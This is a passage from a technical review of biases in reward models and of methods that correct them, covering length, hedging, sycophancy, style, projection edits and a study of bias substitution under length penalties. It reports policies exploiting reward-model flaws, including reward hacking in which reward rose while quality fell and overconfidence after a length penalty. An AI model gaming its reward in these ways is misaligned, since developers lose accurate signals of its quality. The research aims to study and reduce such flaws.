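| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
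| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

The oldest reward model, built on a small language model called DeBERTa, favoured longer answers. It did better than guessing when the correct solutions were long, but projection reduced its accuracy to about the level of guessing, so its scores had depended on length rather than on whether the maths was correct.

All four newer models had the opposite bias. Expanding the correct solution lowered their accuracy by 8 to 25 points, and projection reduced the loss to between 3 and 6 points. The improvement for the Llama-based Skywork model was too small to rule out chance.

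Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to training data that developers had curated against verbosity. The Skywork V2 models were trained on the 26-million-pair collection described earlier, and the AllenAI model was released alongside RewardBench 2. The test doesn't isolate the effect of curation, because the DeBERTa model also differs in size and architecture. But training does seem to affect the size of the penalty. Two of the newer models start from 8-billion-parameter Llama models, yet the penalty for expanding the solution was 7.5 points for one and 25 for the other.

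If curation did cause the reversal, then improving the preference data can overcorrect a bias just as a badly chosen penalty can. General benchmarks may not reveal the overcorrection, since the Llama-based Skywork model led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time of the study. A reward model can reasonably score padded answers somewhat lower, since people also tended to reject them in Bharadwaj and colleagues' test, but it shouldn't score a wrong solution above a correct one because the correct one is padded.

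The size of the penalty is less certain than it appears in the table. Fein and colleagues report checking the original solutions but do not mention checking the expanded ones, which may contain new mistakes. They also rewrote only one solution in each comparison, so unintended changes from rewriting could have affected both the test and the direction they removed. Reber and colleagues rewrite twice to avoid this problem.

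The reversal may also be limited to padding. On ordinary answers from RewardBench 2, all four newer models still tended to score longer answers higher, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. Projection cut the DeBERTa model's correlation from 0.61 to 0.07, but it raised the AllenAI model's from 0.37 to 0.44 and changed the others only slightly. Fein and colleagues expected such increases because projection offsets a penalty on verbosity. The AllenAI model got worse by the standard of Huang and colleagues, who try to remove the correlation between length and score.

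### Hedged answers

For uncertainty, Fein and colleagues used multiple-choice questions from four datasets covering maths, reasoning and general knowledge. Each answer appeared in a direct form and in a hedged form that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They argue that a reward model able to answer the questions should rank the four possibilities as follows:

$$r(\text{correct}) \ge r(\text{correct, hedged}) \ge r(\text{incorrect, hedged}) \ge r(\text{incorrect})$$

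Hedging the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. The drop ranged from 9 points for the DeBERTa model to 31 for the smallest Skywork model. Training on these scores would encourage a policy to state guesses as facts. After projection, the average drop was close to zero.

The corrected scores also reflected whether the reward models could identify the correct answer. Before projection, the Llama-based Skywork model scored the direct form of a correct answer above the hedged form at least 87% of the time on every dataset, whether or not it could pick out that answer unaided. Afterwards it did so 59% to 74% of the time on questions it got right and 23% to 51% of the time on questions it got wrong, a difference the bias had hidden. Projection removed most of the penalty on hedging but introduced some errors in the opposite direction. Even on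 questions it got right, the model now scored the hedged form higher in 26% to 41% of cases, when the direct form should have scored higher.

A related test shows that removing a bias direction completely can make a reward model worse. Fein and colleagues added a label of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers. They then measured how well the label each reward model scored highest correlated with whether the model could identify the correct answer, which is close to calibration in the forecasting sense. For the larger Qwen-based Skywork model, full projection raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For the Llama-based one, full projection lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13, while projection at half strength left it unchanged. The right strength therefore depends on the reward model, and finding it requires answers marked as correct or incorrect.

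### Position bias and general accuracy

Reward models can also favour an answer because of its place in a list of options. When the correct option in the maths questions moved between A, B, C and D, the DeBERTa model's accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 27.7 points. Projection reduced this to 4.3. The Llama-based Skywork model had a milder bias, at 7.6 points, and projection didn't help. Results were mixed for the other models, so the evidence for using projection against position bias is weaker than for length or hedging.

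To check for damage to general accuracy, Fein and colleagues ran the corrected models on RewardBench 2. The average score was 70.1% both before correction and after removing uncertainty, and 69.3% after removing length, position, or all three together. Their statistical test only ruled out losses of more than five points, but most of the measured losses were far smaller. The largest loss for a newer model was 1.9 points, when they removed length from the AllenAI model. The DeBERTa model is uninformative here because it scored 26.4%, barely better than guessing.

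The length correction also improved the answers chosen by best-of-N selection for four of five reward models, according to a review of its results in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026).

### Sycophancy and a model's style

Projection was much less successful against sycophancy. Fein and colleagues added a suggestion to each question, such as "I think the answer is B", and recorded whether the reward model favoured an answer that agreed with it. Even on questions they answered correctly without a suggestion, the five models favoured the user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. The AllenAI model did so 58% of the time, so recent models aren't necessarily less sycophantic.

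To correct this, they removed the direction separating answers that agree with the user from answers that don't. On BigBench, a set of varied reasoning tasks, this cut the larger Qwen-based Skywork model's agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But correct suggestions also helped the model less often on questions it had got wrong (16.8%, down from 57.0%). In maths, the change made the AllenAI model accept wrong suggestions more often (88.7%, up from 75.6%) and benefit from correct ones much less often (27.6%, down from 96.3%).

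How they built the direction explains this failure. The direction represents agreement, and an answer agrees with the user in the same way whether the user is right or wrong. Removing it is like penalising all agreement, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues' distinction between warranted and unwarranted agreement is a reason not to do that.

Fein and colleagues also found that reward models are sensitive to the writing styles of particular language models. They measured how typical a text is of language model $m$ compared with a panel of other models:

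$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \operatorname*{median}_{k \neq m}\, s_k(y \mid x)$$

Here $s_m$ is the log-probability that model $m$ assigns to the answer, divided by the answer's size in bytes. Subtracting the median matters because some texts are easy for every language model to predict. Across 4,800 answers and ten language models, the correlation between $\Delta s_m$ and reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Some of this effect may be legitimate, because text typical of a capable model may also be better. If the higher scores reflect only style, though, a policy that already writes this way will receive higher rewards without giving better answers.

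### How firm is the division?

Fein and colleagues call length, uncertainty and position low-complexity biases, which a linear correction can reduce. They call sycophancy and style high-complexity biases, which are hard to reduce this way. To test this division separately from the corrections, they trained a linear classifier to tell two sets of activations apart, removed the direction it used, and trained a second classifier on what remained. If one direction carries all the information that distinguishes the two sets, the second classifier should do no better than guessing.

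Each classifier's score is the probability that it ranks a random example from one set above a random example from the other, so 0.5 means guessing and 1.0 means perfect separation. The table gives the range across the five reward models.

| Feature | First classifier | After removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Uncertainty | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Position | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
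| Style | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |
| Sycophancy | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |

The pattern is clear for uncertainty and, except in the smallest Skywork model, for length. The boundary between position and style is much less clear. Fein and colleagues put them in different groups, although both were moderately easy to separate at first and close to chance after one removal. The case against correcting style rests on this test and on their argument that style depends on the prompt. They did not directly try to correct the rewards for style.

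The results for length and sycophancy aren't quite comparable. The length classifier had to tell verbose answers from concise ones, while the sycophancy classifier had to tell agreement with a wrong suggestion from agreement with a correct one, which is harder than telling agreement from disagreement. The equivalent task for length would be to separate useless padding from useful detail, and a linear classifier might struggle with that too. A more cautious reading is that developers can use one direction to remove a surface feature, but they usually want to remove sycophancy only when the user is wrong.

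A newer method gives some reason for optimism about linear corrections. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, change the weights that turn activations into a score:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \lambda\,\frac{w^\top C}{C^\top C}\,C$$

This changes the score exactly as projecting direction $C$ out of the activations with strength $\lambda$ would, apart from a tiny constant in the denominator. The method differs in how it chooses the direction and strength. $C$ captures how the activations vary with a learned measure of the feature across ordinary answers. For $\lambda$, the method picks the value that changes scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than a set amount. The method prepares edits for seven features, including sycophancy, and selects up to four for each new dataset.

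Liu and colleagues trained two policies on the edited scores, and a Claude model rated them as less sycophantic than policies trained on the original scores (0.04 versus 0.08 for one, 0.03 versus 0.11 for the other). Ratings of overall quality were the same or higher. Since the training combined several edits, the sycophancy edit may not have caused the drop, and the ratings don't show whether the policies still agreed with users who were right.

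Their benchmark results compare these edits with retraining on constructed pairs. One test contains 1,000 pairs in which Chatbot Arena voters preferred the shorter answer, even though the longer one had at least as much formatting. The edits raised average accuracy from 32.8% to 50.8%, while retraining reached 37.0%. However, a rule that always picks the shorter answer would score 100% on this test. The test therefore measures how much a method reduces a reward model's preference for longer answers, but it can't detect overcorrection.

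### Sparse features and individual neurons

The Easy, Normal and Hard splits of RM-Bench can detect overcorrection better, because the more elaborate answer is correct on Easy and wrong on Hard. Two other methods that edit activations have been tested on all three splits.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, target Markdown formatting such as headers, lists and bold text. They use sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features respond to something recognisable, such as the asterisks around bold text. Sun and colleagues took 500 answers in two versions with the same wording, one with Markdown and one without, and measured how much more active each feature was in the Markdown version. They ranked features by

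$$\text{score}_j = \frac{\bar\mu_j}{\bar\sigma_j + \epsilon}$$

where $\bar\mu_j$ is the average difference for feature $j$, $\bar\sigma_j$ is its spread, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. A high score means that the feature responds to Markdown strongly and consistently. They set the top ten features to zero and converted the result back into activations. Most of the highest-ranked features were in the first few layers, where a model processes the surface of a text.

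Across six reward models, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on Hard, fell by 5.1 on Easy and fell by 1.0 on Normal. The loss on Easy may not be damage, since a reward model that picked the right answer because of its formatting should do worse there once formatting stops helping. Normal is a better test of how well the models judge content, and the small loss there suggests that they kept most of this ability. The gap between Easy and Hard shrank from about 42 points to 30, so much of the style bias remained.

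The selected features didn't transfer safely between reward models. When Sun and colleagues took features found in a Skywork model and removed them from the Tulu 3 reward model, its accuracy on Hard rose by 28 points but fell by 38 on Easy and 10 on Normal. Both models are based on the same version of Llama, so two reward models can share a representation but use it differently.

Sun and colleagues also tried directly subtracting the average difference between Markdown and plain activations. Overall accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%, and they conclude that effective debiasing requires sparse features. That conclusion goes too far, because subtraction removes the same amount from every answer, even one without any Markdown. A fairer comparison would use projection in the same layers, which removes only the component each answer has along that difference.

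Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, edit individual neurons instead. Their method, CIRM, finds neurons whose activity correlates with one of five countable features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words shared with the prompt. It then fixes those neurons at their median values, $m^*$, and compares two answers by

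$$r(y_1, m^*) - r(y_2, m^*)$$

These neurons can no longer contribute to a difference in score. CIRM changed 1.7% of the neurons in one reward model and 0.085% in another. Most neurons linked to the features were again in early layers.

Shinoda and colleagues compared CIRM with two earlier length corrections: the fixed penalty and the local regression of Huang and colleagues. The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench.

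| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX | Fixed penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| FsfairX | Local regression | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX | CIRM | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |
| GRM (2B) | None | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM (2B) | Fixed penalty | 84.0% | 71.6% | 51.3% | 68.9% |
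| GRM (2B) | Local regression | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| GRM (2B) | CIRM | 86.2% | 71.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% |

The earlier corrections raised scores on Hard and lowered them on Easy for both reward models. For GRM, local regression made the two splits almost equal, which is close to what we would expect if style did not affect its rewards. For FsfairX, it reversed the bias, so the model scored 20 points higher when the correct answer was the plainer one. This reversal did not show in the overall score, which stayed at 71.3%.

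CIRM mostly avoided the trade-off, but it also corrected very little. FsfairX did no better on Hard with CIRM, and it chose the longer answer in 63% of the new preference pairs it labelled, with or without CIRM. On RewardBench, CIRM raised FsfairX's accuracy by only 0.1 points, while the fixed penalty raised it by 3.0 and local regression by 3.4. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that their procedure for choosing the number of neurons may have selected too few in this model.

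They also trained two policies with labels from each reward model. Across the four combinations of policy and reward model, the fixed penalty raised the length-controlled win rate and lowered the ordinary win rate, each by 3 to 7 points. CIRM raised the length-controlled rate by 0.4 to 4.4 points, and the ordinary rate also rose in three of the four. An AI judge made these comparisons, so the results don't show whether people would prefer the longer answers that CIRM preserved or the shorter ones that the penalty produced.

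## A length penalty that produced overconfidence

Most tests of a correction measure the targeted bias and some form of general quality, but few track other biases. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues argue that a correction can remove the targeted bias and still do harm, because a policy that no longer gains from one bias may exploit another. This argument is probably the strongest challenge to targeted calibration. The main evidence is a training experiment in which a length penalty left a policy overconfident and less accurate.

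### The training runs

The researchers trained a Llama policy with 3 billion parameters against the Llama-based Skywork V2 reward model. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which draws several answers to each prompt, here four, and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. From each score they subtracted a penalty based on the answer's length in tokens, $n$:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n(y)}{100}$$

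At $\lambda = 8$, an answer with 50 extra tokens needs a score 4 points higher to earn the same reward. The researchers tried three penalty strengths, with four runs of 600 steps at each. The table gives averages over the four runs, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 192 | 204 [194, 212] | 188 [181, 195] | 170 [161, 179] |
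| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 60% | 61% [59, 62] | 61% [59, 63] | 62% [60, 63] |
| Trivia accuracy (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% [53, 58] | 52% [47, 57] | 41% [29, 52] |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 [0.78, 0.82] | 0.82 [0.80, 0.83] | 0.84 [0.82, 0.85] |
| Separation of right from wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 [0.71, 0.74] | 0.71 [0.67, 0.74] | 0.65 [0.62, 0.69] |
| Correct answers abandoned | 65% | 58% [52, 64] | 65% [59, 70] | 60% [54, 66] |

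For the trivia test, the policy answered 1,000 questions in its own words and gave a probability that each answer was right. The separation score is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The last row measures sycophancy as the share of correct answers that the policy changed to wrong ones after the user questioned them.

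Training without a penalty left trivia accuracy and confidence unchanged, so the penalty caused the change, not reinforcement learning in general. Most of the overconfidence came from lost accuracy. Between $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 8$, stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 15 points. A well-calibrated policy would have become less confident as its accuracy fell. Scaling down all the stated probabilities would reduce the overconfidence, but it wouldn't improve the separation score, because the probabilities would stay in the same order.

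The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain. With 1,000 questions per run, sampling error alone would give a much narrower interval than 29% to 52%, so the four runs must have differed widely. One or two bad runs may account for much of the drop.

The cause is also uncertain. Trivia answers are short, so shorter responses should still have had room for them. The policy may have refused to answer more often, which Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure. They consider this explanation unlikely, partly because the grader compared each answer with a fixed key, but a refusal would also fail that comparison.

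### How suppressing length can raise confidence

Bias features often occur together. Beginning an answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" makes it both longer and less confident. Fein and colleagues found that reward models, including this one, score hedged answers lower. Under a length penalty, a policy that drops the hedge therefore earns more reward, both because the answer is shorter and because the reward model scores it higher.

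Lamparth and colleagues work out a simplified case that shows when this happens. Suppose the reward model's score is

$$r = aL + bC + Q$$

where $L$ is length, $C$ is stated confidence and $Q$ is real quality. Each is measured in standard deviations from its average among the starting policy's answers. If the three follow a joint normal distribution, the optimal policy shifts each average by β times that feature's covariance with the score. With no correlation between confidence and quality, the new averages are

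$$\mathbb{E}[C] = \beta\,(b + a\,\rho_{LC}), \qquad \mathbb{E}[Q] = \beta\,(1 + a\,\rho_{LQ})$$

where $\rho_{LC}$ is the correlation of length with confidence and $\rho_{LQ}$ its correlation with quality. Removing the length term sets $a$ to zero, which changes confidence by $-\beta a \rho_{LC}$ and quality by $-\beta a \rho_{LQ}$.

Let $a = b = \beta = 1$, with $\rho_{LC} = -0.5$ because hedged answers are longer, and $\rho_{LQ} = 0.3$ because longer answers are somewhat better. The correction raises the optimal policy's average confidence from 0.5 to 1.0 and lowers its average quality from 1.3 to 1.0. The reward model's bonus for confidence stays the same, but the correction removes the length bonus, which had partly offset it by favouring hedged answers.

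If $\rho_{LC}$ were positive, the same correction would reduce confidence, so correcting one bias can weaken another. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Beigi and colleagues in which a policy trained to exploit verbosity also showed more sycophancy, and vice versa, so penalizing verbosity might also reduce sycophancy.

Their own data suggest the opposite. They analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posters whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that an AI judge classed as endorsing the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the post. However, when the same models gave a separate verdict on who was at fault, the verdict was not reliably linked to the length of the answer. In the training runs, the length penalty had no clear effect on sycophancy.

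### Success, substitution and overcorrection

To classify a correction, Lamparth and colleagues compare the policy trained on the corrected reward with the policy trained on the original one. They distinguish these main outcomes:

- **Successful mitigation:** real quality rises and no other bias feature changes.
- **Contaminated success:** real quality rises, but another bias feature changes too.
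- **Bias substitution:** another bias feature changes and real quality stays the same or falls.
- **Overcorrection:** real quality falls and no other bias feature changes.

By these definitions, the runs at $\lambda = 8$ are a case of harmful substitution if we measure real quality by trivia accuracy, but neutral substitution if we measure it by MMLU accuracy, which didn't change. Without the small rise in stated confidence, the same loss of trivia accuracy would count as overcorrection. The penalty may also have overcorrected in the wider sense of removing a real quality signal.

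### Why test-set scores can't tell them apart

The first of their two theorems is that no score computed on a fixed test set can always distinguish these outcomes. Such scores include accuracy on RewardBench or RM-Bench and the correlation between length and reward. The theorem holds even if the researchers know the real quality of every answer in the test set.

The proof holds the reward model, the correction and the test set fixed and varies only the starting policy. The table uses the simplified case above, with $a = b = 1$.

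| Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5β | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5β | +0.5β | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5β | −0.1β | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5β | Overcorrection |

These correlations describe the starting policy's answers. The test set contains other answers, which are the same in all four rows, so every score computed from it is the same too. (The published proof uses a correlation of +0.5 in the middle rows. The second bias feature then becomes rarer, which the definitions also count as a change.)

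Ranking accuracy also ignores the size of score gaps. If a correction halves every gap, the rankings stay the same, but the policy trains as if β were half as large. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the spread of scores before and after a correction.

The theorem proves that such cases exist, but it does not prove that they are common. Test-set accuracy still correlates with policy performance. Lamparth and colleagues cite experiments by Wen and colleagues with ten reward models, in which RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results under best-of-N and 0.61 with those after reinforcement learning.

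The proof also requires a test set that differs from the starting policy's own answers. If the test answers come from that policy, a researcher who knows β can estimate what the optimal policy would do, without training it, by weighting each answer by $e^{\beta r}$. This estimate becomes unreliable when the optimal policy favours answers that the starting policy rarely gives.

According to the second theorem, sufficient evidence consists of the real quality of both policies' answers and the average of every other bias feature in those answers. This follows almost directly from the definitions, which use the same quantities. In practice, nobody has a perfect measure of quality or a complete list of biases, so a test that finds no substitution can rule it out only among the measured features.

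Lamparth and colleagues suggest testing each correction with best-of-N or a short training run, using at least two starting policies from different model families. They would track at least length, confidence and sycophancy. The quality judge should also use different criteria from the reward model, or it may reward the same faults.

### Two published corrections under best-of-N

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two length corrections. Huang and colleagues fit a length curve by local regression and subtract it from the scores, while Fein and colleagues use a projection to remove a length direction from the activations. Lamparth and Fein both worked on the retest and on the projection paper, so they were comparing their own method with a rival's.

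A Llama policy with 1 billion parameters generated 64 answers to each prompt. The five reward models that Fein and colleagues had used then picked the best answer with and without each correction. The researchers fitted the corrections on one set of prompts and tested them on another.

On AlpacaEval prompts, local regression cut the average absolute correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers pooled. But best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt, and the correlation within prompts did not change in the same way. The last two columns give the length-controlled win rate of the answers chosen after correction against those chosen before it, so 50% means no change.

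| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, before | After local regression | After projection | Win rate, local regression | Win rate, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
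| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

After local regression, all four newer reward models favoured shorter answers within prompts, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than the original. In their conference abstract, Lamparth and colleagues describe this as bias reintroduced on three of four leading reward models, though "reversed" would be more accurate for two of those three.

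Pooling causes the problem because it mixes the length trend within prompts with the trend between prompts. Suppose 100 extra words raise an answer's score by 0.2 points compared with other answers to the same prompt. Suppose also that prompts calling for long answers receive higher scores in general, so that 100 extra words go with 0.6 extra points in the pooled data. Subtracting 0.6 points per 100 words removes the pooled trend, but within each prompt, 100 extra words now lower the score by 0.4 points. The part of the trend that comes from differences between prompts should not have been subtracted, because it doesn't affect which answer wins.

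On the GSM8K maths problems, local regression had the opposite effect and made all four newer reward models favour longer solutions, with correlations from 0.074 to 0.146. This is probably because harder problems have longer solutions and lower scores, so the fitted curve sloped downwards and subtracting it added a bonus for length. The AllenAI model's best-of-64 accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%, while the other four changed by less than a percentage point.

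These results are a good reason to fit length corrections within prompts, as Lamparth and colleagues recommend, but they are weaker evidence that the corrections do harm. The win rates after local regression are all within two points of 50%, and length-controlled win rates can still shift with answer length. The retest also used the default strength for Huang and colleagues' correction, although they had provided a setting to adjust it.

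Projection did better, reducing the within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval for every reward model and improving the chosen answers for four of the five. The exception was the AllenAI model, which already slightly favoured shorter answers. Its win rate fell to 46.2% even though its correlation moved closer to zero, so bias on the targeted feature was a poor predictor of the result.

The retest didn't measure confidence or sycophancy in the chosen answers, so it can't confirm bias substitution. The finding about overconfidence comes only from the training runs with a fixed penalty.

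### Thirty papers on reducing bias

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 papers on reducing bias in reward models or in preference training, and found that none had enough evidence to show successful mitigation by their definition. In five, real quality fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these, by Huang and colleagues and by Fein and colleagues, comes from the retest. Another twelve reported better policies but didn't track enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen didn't isolate the correction's effect on policy quality.

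This standard is demanding, and failing to meet it isn't evidence of harm. A paper that reports a better policy may well be right. The most useful finding is that none of the 30 papers measured how confident the resulting policies were, although hedging is one of the first things a length penalty is likely to remove.

Two of the results they review resemble their own. Park and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO, and at one training setting the policy's win rate on a summarisation task fell from about 56% to 45%. Miao and colleagues applied a fixed length penalty to three policies during reinforcement learning. Quality still declined late in training, and the remaining fault was excessive refusals, which the penalty didn't address. They showed this through examples and didn't compare refusal rates with an unpenalised policy, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

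### How far the penalty experiment reaches

The training runs used one small policy, one reward model and one set of prompts, and a single AI judge graded the trivia answers. A larger policy might lose less accuracy, or it might find other ways to earn reward, since this Skywork reward model has other biases. The automated search described earlier tested 17 suspected biases in the model and found 10 that it rewarded and an AI judge rated unfavorably.

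The larger doubt is about the penalties, which Lamparth and colleagues chose in advance and made large. Most published corrections instead estimate how much a reward model favours length and subtract that amount. If a token is about four characters, $\lambda = 4$ penalises each character roughly ten times as much as the fixed penalty that Huang and colleagues used as a baseline, and $\lambda = 8$ roughly twenty times as much. The comparison is rough because reward models differ in the range of their scores.

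The penalty at $\lambda = 8$ may not even meet their own definition of a mitigation, which is any change to a reward model that makes its score depend less on the feature. Suppose the original score rises by $s$ points per 100 tokens, with other features held fixed. The penalty changes this to $s - \lambda$, and the dependence becomes weaker only if

$$|s - \lambda| < |s|, \qquad \text{which requires } s > \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

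At $\lambda = 8$, the reward model must have been adding more than 4 points per 100 tokens, a figure Lamparth and colleagues don't report. Training without a penalty lengthened answers only from 192 to 204 tokens, which gives little sign of such a strong preference for length. But training answers were limited to 256 tokens, so they had little room to grow.

The answer lengths also suggest that the stronger penalty, $\lambda = 8$, went too far. At $\lambda = 4$, the policy's answers averaged 188 tokens, close to their length before training, and no change in accuracy or confidence was clearly larger than chance. Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to the small number of runs, and they may be right, since the estimates tend in the same direction as at $\lambda = 8$. But clear harm appeared only when the penalty had made answers shorter than before training.

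Estimated corrections can shorten answers by as much as the 17% seen here, and Huang and colleagues' correction did so without lowering the average score on eight benchmarks of general ability. But that average could hide a drop on one benchmark, and nobody measured the policies' confidence, so their results don't rule out a loss like the one seen here.

The conclusion also depends on which biases Lamparth and colleagues chose to track. Of the two untargeted biases they tracked, confidence rose and sycophancy didn't clearly change. They didn't test their explanation directly by checking whether the reward model's scores for the trained policy's answers depended more on confidence. The experiment is good evidence that a strong length penalty can damage a policy in ways that length and multiple-choice accuracy don't reveal, but weaker evidence that the policy had moved from exploiting length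 to exploiting confidence.

### Does the argument also apply to human data?

Lamparth and colleagues define a mitigation by its effect on the reward model's scores, regardless of how the model is changed. Adding human comparisons could therefore qualify if it made the scores depend less on length, as the forum votes did. They expect the first theorem to hold for methods that retrain on different data or with a different loss, which they discuss in the case of DPO, but they don't prove it.

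The proof seems straightforward to extend to a separate reward model. It needs only two sets of scores, one that depends on length and one that doesn't, and the second can come from either a formula or new training data. Developers can use the same retrained reward model with four different starting policies and get four different outcomes. A better score on a fixed test set is therefore no more conclusive for human data than for a length penalty.

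The likely side effects are different, however. A correction aimed only at length leaves the confidence bonus, $b$, unchanged, while new human comparisons can change every weight at once. If, in the earlier example, they remove the length term and also reduce $b$ from 1 to 0.4, average confidence falls from 0.5 to 0.4 instead of rising to 1.0. It is doubtful that real comparisons would reduce $b$, because Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that human raters are biased against expressions of uncertainty and miss more errors in assertive answers. Votes from such raters could increase the bonus.

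Correcting several named biases together is another way to change more than one weight. Liu and colleagues criticise earlier editing methods for applying a fixed correction to a single bias chosen in advance. Their BiasReducer instead selects several edits for each dataset. This leaves fewer biases to exploit, but the theorem still applies if researchers check the result only on a fixed test set.

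Changing the training data appears to have side effects. Singhal and colleagues balanced WebGPT, a set of human comparisons, by length. The correlation between length and score fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is close to chance. When Wang, Donoway and Murfet reweighted their data, performance on safety prompts that deserved an answer fell by 44 points on the Easy split, because the new weights reduced the influence of pairs in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal.

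*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a more direct test. The researchers collected the exploits a policy found during training. They then trained a new reward model on new pairs, in which the preferred answer had a high original score and none of these exploits, and the rejected answer had at least one. A policy trained against the new model first improved on the MindEval benchmark, then got worse while its reward kept rising. Most of its exploits were different from the earlier ones.

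In all three cases, researchers built, balanced or reweighted data to remove particular faults, which this report calls targeted calibration. The cases don't show what a larger and more varied set of human comparisons would do. To find out, researchers would have to train policies on a reward model's scores before and after it learned from such a set, then compare the policies' confidence, sycophancy and accuracy.

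## Why targeted calibration might work better, premise by premise

The argument for targeted calibration over more human preference data has four premises:

1. Raters share the bias, so more of their labels reproduce it.
2. In natural pairs, a bias feature and quality move together, so preference data can't separate their effects. Constructed pairs can.
3. Targeted calibration needs hundreds of examples, where preference data may need about 100,000 pairs.
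4. Developers can name the bias in advance, and say how much of it is excess.

Either a shared bias or inseparable features would be enough to limit what additional votes can achieve. But targeted calibration can't begin until someone identifies the bias.

### Do raters share the bias?

Reward models copy biases from their labels. *From Constitutions to Control* tested this by having language models read a description of a person and recommend one of two jobs, one with at least 90% women and the other with at most 10%. Each description appeared once with a woman's name and once with a man's. In the original AI-labelled pairs, the winning answer matched the gender stereotype 52% to 58% of the time. The researchers reversed the labels on a growing share of the pairs that didn't match, up to all of them, and fine-tuned five reward models on the resulting data. As the bias in the labels grew,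 policies trained on these reward models' choices gave more stereotyped recommendations, even for films, although the training covered only jobs.

More labels with the same bias would only make the reward model learn that bias more precisely, as in the earlier example where 62% of raters favoured agreement with a false belief.

However, raters don't all lean the same way, as the contrast between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment showed. Human datasets also differ in quality. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained policies on several human datasets. One widely used dataset gave much worse results than another, even after the researchers removed duplicates and restricted the topics.

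Who writes the prompts may explain part of the difference. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of medical experts, who ask about specialised topics and also like technical answers. If people vote only on answers to their own prompts, a reward model trained on those votes can't separate jargon that suits the topic from jargon that suits the reader.

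They tested a similar problem on a version of HH with synthetic labels added, so that every pair had one label for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. In the most extreme training set, each kind of label appeared only with the prompts that people had written for it. All three reward models scored just below 55% on the combinations they hadn't seen. Accuracy rose as the training set mixed prompts and labels more. Giving raters prompts at random would therefore remove one source of bias without anyone having to identify it, though it wouldn't help with a bias that nearly all raters share.

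### Can natural pairs separate length from quality?

The second premise is about identifiability. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls a preference model identifiable if an infinite, exhaustive set of its choices is enough to recover a reward that leads to the same behaviour as the original.

Suppose an answer contains $q$ relevant facts and runs to $\ell$ hundred words, and every answer in the training data uses 100 words per fact. Two reward formulas then fit equally well:

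$$r_A = q, \qquad r_B = \ell$$

The table gives each formula's predicted chance that people prefer the first answer in a pair.

| Pair | $r_A$ (facts) | $r_B$ (length) |
|---|---|---|
| Training: 3 facts in 300 words, or 1 fact in 100 words | 88% | 88% |
| New: 3 facts in 200 words, or 2 facts in 400 words | 73% | 12% |
| Constructed: 2 facts in 400 words, or the same 2 facts in 200 words | 50% | 88% |

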